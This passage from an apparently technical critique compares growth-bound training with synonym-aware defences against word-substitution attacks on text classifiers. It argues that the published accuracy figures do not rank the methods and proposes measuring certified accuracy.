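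Converting the denominators does not correct for this, and the remaining bias may work against the growth-bound methods. In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) class interval training, SEM, ATFL and ASCC as defences that rely on knowing the attacker's synonyms. The copied results come from attacks that used the synonyms these defences had trained on, and the defences would probably score lower against attacks that used HowNet synonyms. Growth-bound training of the CNN does not have this advantage, because M depends only on the network's weights and the training therefore uses no synonym list.

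We can reasonably conclude that growth-bound training protects networks much better than ordinary training. Ordinary networks classified at most 12.2% of sentences correctly under these attacks, and the gap between the two kinds of training is too wide for the choice of denominator to explain. The published scores do not establish that either growth-bound method is better than interval training, ASCC or FTML, or that the tensor improves on the matrix. They also provide no lower bound on robust accuracy.

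The missing measurement is certified accuracy. For each test sentence, the researchers would compute the largest sum that the allowed substitutes can produce and certify the sentence if the correct label's lead exceeds that sum. They would then divide the number of certified sentences by the total number of test sentences, including misclassified ones. For the CNN, they could also run interval bounds on the trained network. Attacking the same sentences with the same substitutes would give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Repeating both measurements for GBM, S-GBT and the older defences would show how they rank.
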